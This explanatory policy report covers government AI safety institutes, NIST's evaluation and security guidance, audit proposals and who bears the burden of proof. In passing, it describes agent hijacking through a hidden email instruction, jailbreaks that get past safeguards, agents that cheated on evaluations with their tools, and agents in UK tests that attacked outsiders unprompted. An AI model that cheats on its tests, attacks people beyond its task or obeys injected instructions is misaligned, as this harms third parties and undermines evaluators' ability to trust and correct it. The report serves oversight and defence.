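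NIST wrote AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff, but also asked buyers for comments. A buyer such as a hospital might be choosing between a model with a reported score of 80% and one with 85%. If the first was scored on one attempt at each question and the second on the best of five, the first may well be the better model. The hospital can't tell unless both reports give the number of attempts.

The centre and another part of NIST also published AI 800-3, on using statistical models to make benchmark results more reliable, and announced it in NIST's *New Report* in 2026. AI 800-3 has much the same purpose as the UK institute's HiBayES software.

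The centre said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2. Some commenters published their own, including Princeton University, whose *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on its researchers' work on how reliable agents are. But if most comments remain unpublished, outsiders will find it hard to work out who asked for a particular change.

Agents need separate security advice because they act on what they read. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read during a task. For example, a company might ask an agent to summarise an email that contains a hidden line telling it to forward confidential files. Based on the centre's experiments, NIST advised evaluators to keep adapting their attacks, since a system that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

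In January 2026 the centre asked the public for advice on securing agents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) listed measures that some organisations already used, such as *least privilege*, which means giving an agent access only to what its task requires. People had 60 days to send examples and recommendations for future guidelines, according to CIO Dive.

By May the centre and NIST's cybersecurity staff had started drafting *overlays*, sets of basic security measures for particular kinds of AI system. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) quotes an official working on them as saying that under the current administration "everything does have to move faster".

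Two more American drafts came out in November 2026. On 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a classification of attacks on agents and ways to limit the damage, with comments due by 18 December. The centre's draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), followed on the 24th and is open for comment until 22 February. Agreed methods would be especially useful for measuring uplift, because results depend heavily on who takes part and what other tools they have.

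The UK institute has given more specific advice on evaluating safeguards. In February 2025 it published principles under which a developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, then describes them, collects evidence that they are good enough, plans further checks after release and justifies its conclusion. This resembles the fifth objective of AI 800-1, but the developer must also explain why the evidence supports the decision.

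*AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the institute published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. Such guidance can address problems that arise before a model is ready for a pre-deployment test.

Japan's institute published guides to evaluation and to red teaming in 2024. Its evaluation guide is broader than AI 800-1 and covers fairness and privacy.

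*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the international network, now known as NAAIMES, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. The document (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to build an evaluation, interpret the results or red-team safeguards. It also leaves out tests of agents, for which it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other sources. These are some of the hardest parts of testing, so the document is best seen as a modest start.

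### Who follows the advice

Voluntary guidance can come into use through companies' own safety policies, government purchasing, private contracts or laws that cite it, but there is little evidence for most of these routes.

There seems to be no documented case of a developer adopting AI 800-1 in its safety policy. Several companies' policies resemble it in setting thresholds and linking safeguards to test results. But Anthropic and OpenAI published their first such policies in 2023, before NIST released its first draft, so NIST may have learned from them. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting, which shows an interest in shared standards but not that OpenAI follows the existing guidance.

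A government could also refuse to buy a model unless its developer followed certain guidance. NIST hopes that good evaluation practice will inform purchasing decisions, but no government is publicly known to have made following AI 800-1 or AI 800-2 a condition of purchase. A bank could also write the record-keeping part of AI 800-1 into its contract with an AI supplier. No public example is known, but such contracts are usually confidential, so some may well exist.

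The clearest documented case is Texas's AI law, which has been in force since January 2026 and cites NIST's Generative AI Profile, a guide to managing the risks of systems that generate text, images and other content. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the profile or another recognised framework.

The profile is general NIST guidance, separate from the US centre's work on misuse. NIST finished it on the same day it released the first draft of AI 800-1. Legislators will probably be reluctant to give legal weight to a draft that could still change, so AI 800-1 is less likely to influence the law while it remains unfinished.

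California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices into their safety frameworks. The law doesn't require them to follow AI 800-1, but it gives them a reason to cite such guidance.

Companies have a stronger reason to sign Europe's code of practice, because it helps them show that they comply with the AI Act, which the EU AI Office can enforce. Most leading Western developers have signed at least part of it, though Meta refused.

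Other evaluators are the most visible users of the institutes' technical work. The network already refers its readers to AI 800-2, and METR has adopted the UK institute's Inspect software. Software probably spreads more easily than written advice because it saves people work, while following AI 800-1 would add to a developer's work.

Companies in the United States may soon write more of the standards themselves. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The proposal is part of a White House accord with six frontier developers. The organisation might give the centre's guidance some force if it could fine or expel members, much as the American brokerage industry enforces its own rules. It could also write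 weaker standards and make the centre's advice irrelevant.

### Giving advice before the science is settled

Elizabeth Kelly, the US centre's first director, said in December 2024 that it is difficult to recommend safeguards when "we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't". *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux* (Dastin, Li and Hu, 2024) also reports her warning that jailbreaks can be easy and that people can too easily tamper with the digital watermarks that identify AI-made images.

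When NIST wrote AI 800-1, nobody knew reliably which AI safeguards worked. The document therefore lists possible safeguards, such as filtering the training data or blocking suspicious requests, but advises developers to establish that a safeguard works before relying on it. A month after Kelly's remarks, NIST added a warning that safeguards are often "underdeveloped and brittle", and that a model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply if someone rephrases it.

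This advice is sound and won't quickly go out of date, but it is more useful to large companies, which already have red teams that can test a new filter. A small company that wants to know which filter to install still has to find out for itself.

Officials could give somewhat more specific guidance today. The institutes' work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 suggests that several layers of protection can make an attack much harder. There is also better evidence about which protections fail. For example, users can undo the effects of filtering an open model's training data.

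They still could not say how much protection a given set of safeguards provides. Companies have published few comparable measurements, and the UK institute's automated jailbreaks of February 2026 beat even the best-defended systems. Kelly's statement is therefore less true than in 2024, but it still fairly describes the main difficulty.

Advice on testing has developed faster, probably because the institutes have much more experience with testing. The US centre, for example, based AI 800-2 partly on its own evaluations of frontier models.

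Models have created problems that AI 800-1 does not cover, because NIST limited it to deliberate misuse and explicitly excluded accidental harm. In the UK institute's July 2026 tests, nobody had asked the agents to attack outsiders. A developer could follow all 20 practices and still be unprepared for an agent that attacks outsiders unprompted. The newer work on agent security may help, since restricting what an agent can access limits the damage whether an attacker has hijacked it or it has misjudged its task.

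Institutes can't reasonably wait for the science to settle, because developers are releasing models now. SIIA's idea of labelling uncertain advice seems useful, even though a trade association has an interest in making guidance less demanding. For example, giving an agent only the access it needs is a long-established principle of computer security, while the right size for a margin of safety is still mostly a matter of judgement. If NIST labelled its advice this way, developers would know which parts to question, and lawmakers would know which parts were firm enough to cite.

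## Do research, testing and guidance reinforce one another?

Governments usually give research, testing and advice to different organisations. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US centre, said at an event on 31 July 2024 that doing all three was "an unusual function for a government entity" and that the centre needed "a virtuous cycle of research, testing, guidance, all informing each other" (transcript in CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). NIST still lists the three together when it describes its work on AI.

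The interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked why people in a testing body should also do research. He associated fundamental research with the National Science Foundation, which mostly funds universities, and testing with agencies such as the one that oversees car safety.

Kelly's main answer was that too much about AI was still unknown. Even developers couldn't always explain their models' outputs, and nobody knew which safeguards worked best, so testers would have to do some of the science themselves. AI was also changing too fast for the government to issue guidance only once. The centre would have to keep revising its advice, and to do that well it had to follow the research and help steer it. Kelly added that NIST was well suited to this work because its scientists had won Nobel prizes and its earlier work on AI had led to a risk management framework used around the world.

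These are good reasons for a government to do all three kinds of work, but they don't show that one organisation has to. That takes a longer argument, with three premises:

1. Research, testing and guidance each produce something the others need.
2. Those results pass between them better inside one body than between separate bodies.
3. The benefit is greater than the harm done by mixing the roles.

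Research, testing and guidance could help one another and still be better done by separate organisations. Universities study how crashes injure people, laboratories use that research to test cars, and separate safety groups use the test results to advise drivers. Merging organisations so that they share results faster isn't always worthwhile, either. If a drug company merged with its regulator, they would exchange results more quickly, but people would have less reason to trust the regulator's approvals.

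### Does each function help the others?

In a true cycle, each function would help both of the others, which makes six links to check.

| Link | Best documented case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research to testing | The UK institute's Inspect software, which it uses to run its evaluations | Strong |
| Testing to research | The US centre's work on cheating, which began with cheating in its own tests | Strong |
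| Testing to guidance | AI 800-2, which draws on the centre's evaluations of frontier models | Good |
| Research to guidance | AI 800-3, which turns statistical methods into advice for evaluators | Good |
| Guidance to testing | None that is clear | Weak |
| Guidance to research | None, though NIST has listed open questions | Weak |

The most visible links are between research and testing. According to NIST, the US centre and other evaluators found that agents can use their tools to cheat. To improve its evaluations, the centre then built a program to search the transcripts of past ones for cheating. It published the lessons in December 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. In 2026, attacks on outsiders by the UK institute's agents led it to study experimentally why Mythos 5 had behaved that way.

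Those examples all concern research on evaluation. There is much less evidence that more fundamental research changes testing. For instance, there is no public sign that the UK institute's theoretical work on debate has affected how it tests models, although the debate design dates from 2025 and may need more time.

AI 800-3 is an example of research becoming advice. In it, NIST separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Suppose a model reliably answers 80 of 100 chemistry questions correctly and fails the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with almost no uncertainty. But if the 100 questions are a random sample of chemistry questions, the standard error of its generalized accuracy is about 4 percentage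 points. Asking the same 100 questions again won't reduce that error, so the evaluator has to write new ones.

The centre's experience of testing has also influenced advice beyond the United States. It hosted members of the international network in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST says the preliminary consensus there reflected many of the centre's efforts, including the draft of AI 800-2. This is NIST's account of its own influence, but the network's later document also refers readers to AI 800-2.

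Examples of guidance contributing in return are much harder to find. The centre's recent tests may well follow AI 800-2, but the centre based AI 800-2 partly on its existing practice, so a match wouldn't show that the guidance had changed anything.

Writing guidance should also help research by revealing gaps in knowledge. NIST has published a list of open questions about measuring AI, including when a model's reasoning and internal activity can give a more reliable measurement than its answers alone, and how to check an AI model that grades other models. But there seems to be no public record linking a particular study to a gap that someone found while writing guidance.

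The evidence suggests that research and testing inform each other and together produce guidance. Kelly came close to saying this. When Allen suggested that the centre's research was aimed at its guidance, Kelly replied "Exactly" and added that the research should inform testing too.

A month earlier, Kelly had described a slightly different cycle of "research, guidance and real-world use", according to Washington Technology's *Balancing innovation and safety*. Real-world use is probably the missing part. If developers tried the centre's advice and reported what worked, the centre could change its tests and choose better research questions. But AI 800-1 is still a draft, and no developer is known to have adopted it.

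The centre has begun to collect practical experience in other ways. NIST says that another report, AI 800-4, draws on practitioner workshops and a literature review to identify problems that arise after deployment. The centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, to support evaluations when the government buys AI for its USAi service. That could give the centre a group of users to learn from.

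Some of the missing links may exist but go unreported, since an institute has little reason to announce that one of its teams has helped another. The documented cases also don't show how large the benefit is. Inspect clearly helps testers, but nobody has measured how much it improves their results.

### Does it work better inside one body?

Useful knowledge also passes between organisations that share no staff. For example, the international network's best-practice document refers readers who want to test agents to a protocol from METR and two academic papers (NAAIMES). Researchers at Princeton University sent NIST their findings on how reliable agents are in a comment on its draft. METR runs its evaluations on the UK institute's software.

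The UK institute and the US centre both perform all three functions but have had very different results, so comparing the institutes doesn't settle whether the functions reinforce one another. The UK institute has a large research programme and still publishes reports on leading American models. The US centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing such reports. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) describes growing doubts about the centre's independence. Money and political support probably explain more of the difference than how the institutes are organised.

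Institutes with narrower roles have also done useful work. Singapore's led the tests of safeguards in ten languages without a research programme as large as the UK's. Canada's mainly does research, and Japan's has concentrated on evaluation design. None of them has tested as many frontier models as the UK institute, but they have smaller budgets and less access to unreleased models. With so few institutes and so many differences between them, nobody can say how much having all three functions matters by itself.

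The best argument for having one body do research, testing and guidance is that testers learn things they can't tell outsiders. A tester might notice that an unreleased model hides its reasoning in an unusual way. A researcher at the same institute may be able to study this immediately under the existing access agreement. A university researcher may have to wait for the release, and would then see only the public product.

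This advantage is currently substantial. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary users. Some developers have given government institutes more, including access to models' reasoning and internal documents. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations have not included access to a developer's live internal systems.

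But the advantage comes from access, and a government could arrange that for more than one organisation. The TRAINS Taskforce already brings specialists from other agencies into the US centre's tests. A university team could work under similar rules, though each extra team would make leaks more likely.

A body that does research, testing and guidance can also react faster. Within about four months of the July 2026 incident, the UK institute had tightened its controls, studied the behaviour of the model mainly responsible and advised developers on similar problems. A separate standards body would first have needed the details from the institute. Still, having testers and guidance writers in the same body didn't help the US centre finish AI 800-1.

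The case for combining research with testing is stronger than the case for adding guidance. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting one is sometimes blurred, so separating the two can split a single piece of work. Guidance is easier to separate, because the people who write it mostly need the lessons from tests and can often work without access to the model.

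### What mixing the roles costs

An institute that both issues guidance and tests models can end up judging its own advice. If it recommends a safeguard and later finds that the safeguard fails, it has to admit that its advice was wrong. Accountants generally may not consult for a company they audit because they would face the same conflict.

Something close to this happened in June 2026, when the US centre tested the classifier that Anthropic had developed with the government during the export controls. Anthropic reported a favourable verdict, which may well have been correct. But the centre is part of the government that helped develop the classifier, and it published no score that outsiders could check.

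Mingyan Liu makes a related objection to Executive Order 14409 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the NSA helps set the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and also decides which models meet it. Liu argues that this leaves no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. A badly chosen threshold could therefore go unnoticed for years.

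Most of the institutes' work, however, is finding weaknesses so that developers can repair them, rather than deciding whether a model goes on sale, and cooperation helps with this. Brundage and colleagues cite *penetration testers*, whom companies hire to break into their systems. These testers can use hostile methods and still help the company make repairs. The UK institute's weekly meetings with OpenAI worked in much the same way.

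Mixing advice and testing therefore seems worthwhile as long as the results are only advisory. It is much harder to defend when the tester's opinion determines whether a company can sell its product, as the centre's opinion may have done in June.

#### Dependence on the companies

An institute that tests models depends on developers to supply them, whether or not it also does research and issues guidance. Combining these functions could make the effects of that dependence worse, because a company that disliked an institute's guidance could respond by withholding its next model. There is no documented case of this. Anthropic did keep Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, but its reason is not public.

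Developers also influence how people see the results. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that developers have been good at using mildly frightening test results to their own advantage, by choosing who gets access and what to feature in their system cards. The more a test looks like part of a company's publicity, the less people will trust it as a basis for policy. An institute can reduce this suspicion by publishing results that embarrass the company, but then it risks losing access.

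Private evaluators have similar problems. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced about 166 outside evaluations across 75 system cards, roughly two per card. The same evaluators appear repeatedly for different developers, and a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports them. That group is smaller than would be expected by chance, though the study could count only disclosed funding. A publicly funded institute can more easily avoid taking money from the developers whose models it assesses.

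#### Too little money and too much secrecy

The US centre has about $10m a year for all its work. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a moderately thorough audit of a frontier developer would cost $1m or more. At that price, auditing each of the five companies the centre has agreements with once a year would take at least half of its budget. When an important model arrives, a small institute will understandably take people off research and guidance to test it.

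Separating the functions wouldn't necessarily save money, because each new body would need its own managers, computers and security. The bodies would also compete for the same few experts. A government with little to spend might do better to drop some tasks than to split them all among several organisations.

Secrecy harms the exchange more directly. If a test is classified, researchers without clearance can't study the results, and public guidance can't cite them. In November 2026 the centre published draft guidance on measuring uplift (NIST), five months after officials told it to pause its public reports on models. Readers can learn how the centre thinks evaluators should measure uplift, but not what it has found in the latest American models. Recent worked examples would make the advice easier to understand and criticise.

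Some secrecy supports the case for a single body, because colleagues with clearance can share with each other what they can't publish. But Executive Order 14409 moved control of the classified cyber benchmark to other agencies, so the centre, like everyone else, can lose access to the results unless those agencies choose to share them.

### Proposals to separate the roles

Brundage and colleagues propose the most detailed alternative. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, has founded a non-profit institute that calls for outside safety audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The proposed audits would cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety, so they would address some dangers that testing a single model misses.

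The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system and mostly trusts what the company says. The second takes months and requires direct evidence, including a check that the company is deploying the same model the auditor examined. The two highest levels are meant to expose increasingly sophisticated deception, but the methods for them don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

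Private auditors would do most of the auditing, and governments would set minimum requirements and penalise negligent auditors. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that giving one institution all the power over AI oversight would be risky. The argument about concentrated power seems stronger after the events of 2026. The argument about staffing applies less to the UK institute, which has over 100 technical staff.

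Private auditors failed to stop large frauds at Enron and Wirecard, both of which later collapsed. One danger is that an auditor gets most of its income from a few big clients. Other industries commonly treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a warning sign. If all its clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and ten to keep each at 10%. There are barely that many frontier developers in the West, and several auditors would be competing for them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and want progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

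In September, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed one such method in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign each one an auditor so that it couldn't shop around for a lenient one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* similarly suggests that developers pay into a common fund.

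| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Who does the testing | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | The centre, through voluntary guidance | The centre | Taxpayers |
| Executive Order 14409 | National security agencies, in secret | Government agencies; the NSA's director decides which models are covered | Taxpayers |
| Liu's changes to the order | The same agencies | Research centres that work for the government | Taxpayers |
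| Brundage and colleagues | A non-profit body, with government approval of its standards | Private auditors | Mostly the audited companies, until there is an alternative |
| Garcia and Siegel Singh | A federal clearinghouse | Private auditors, whom the clearinghouse assigns | Companies that opt in |

Each of these proposals replaces one conflict of interest with another. Liu's research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, take no money from developers but depend on government contracts. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But their clearinghouse would itself be federal, so an administration could try to influence who gets which audit. Companies could also decline to opt in, and the least careful would have the most reason to. *Frontier AI Auditing* was written partly by people who work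 for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from its recommendations.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, including its duty to publish a safety framework. Checking compliance is easier than judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, and a company with a weak framework might still pass.

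The institutes would still be needed under any of these plans. Auditors need criteria to audit against, and Brundage and colleagues say that nobody has yet agreed on any that are detailed enough. An institute could supply some of them. Auditors who had to apply its guidance at several companies would soon discover which parts were vague or impractical, and the institute could use their complaints to improve its tests and choose research questions. Separating the auditors from the institute might therefore provide the feedback from real-world use that is now missing.

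### Who should have to prove what

Some critics object to the whole approach, however well an institute organises its work. Most evaluation today is based on the assumption that a company may build and release a model unless somebody can show that it is dangerous. The critics say this puts the burden of proof on the people who fear harm, even though the company has the model, the data and most of the experts.

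A negative result shows little, and leading researchers disagree about whether more advanced systems could cause human extinction. Critics argue that with so much at stake, uncertainty should count against the company. In practice it helps the company, because a test that finds nothing lets the release go ahead. The test may also reassure the public, despite the institute's warnings that it doesn't certify safety. Evaluation also takes money and talented people that could otherwise go towards campaigning for binding limits.

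The burden of proof has been reversed before, in medicine. Brundage and colleagues recall that American drug makers did not need approval before selling a new medicine until after 1937, when sulfanilamide products killed more than 100 people. After the thalidomide disaster, the government also required them to show that their drugs worked. Critics of AI evaluation want to reverse the burden of proof for AI before a disaster happens.

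The usual reply is that any rule requires measurement. Suppose a law banned the release of a model that could break into a certain type of network in more than 1% of attempts. If an institute has time for only ten attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, but under today's rules the company can release the model. If the company had to prove with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, the same test would need 299 failures in a row (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%). At $168 an attempt, which was GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the Zero Energy range, that would cost the company about $50,000.

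Good tests can also make strict rules politically possible. The US government issued Executive Order 14409 two months after Anthropic and the UK institute described how well Mythos Preview could hack. Those findings may not have caused the order, but they gave officials a specific danger to respond to. This is some evidence against the claim that evaluation only distracts from regulation, although the order is voluntary.

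The reply doesn't fully answer the critics, because it shows only that evaluation is compatible with a stricter rule. Institutes that spend years testing under the present rule may make it seem normal. Even 299 failures in one set-up wouldn't prove a model safe, and many dangers have no test at all. If companies had to prove safety in a strict sense, they probably couldn't release any new frontier model today. Some critics would welcome that, but people who expect large benefits from AI or think the worst dangers unlikely would think it meant giving up far too much.

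Other positions fall in between. Under an approval rule like the MONITOR Act's, for example, lawmakers could ask for stronger evidence where the possible harm is greater. Officials deciding whether to approve a model would still need tests like those the institutes run now.
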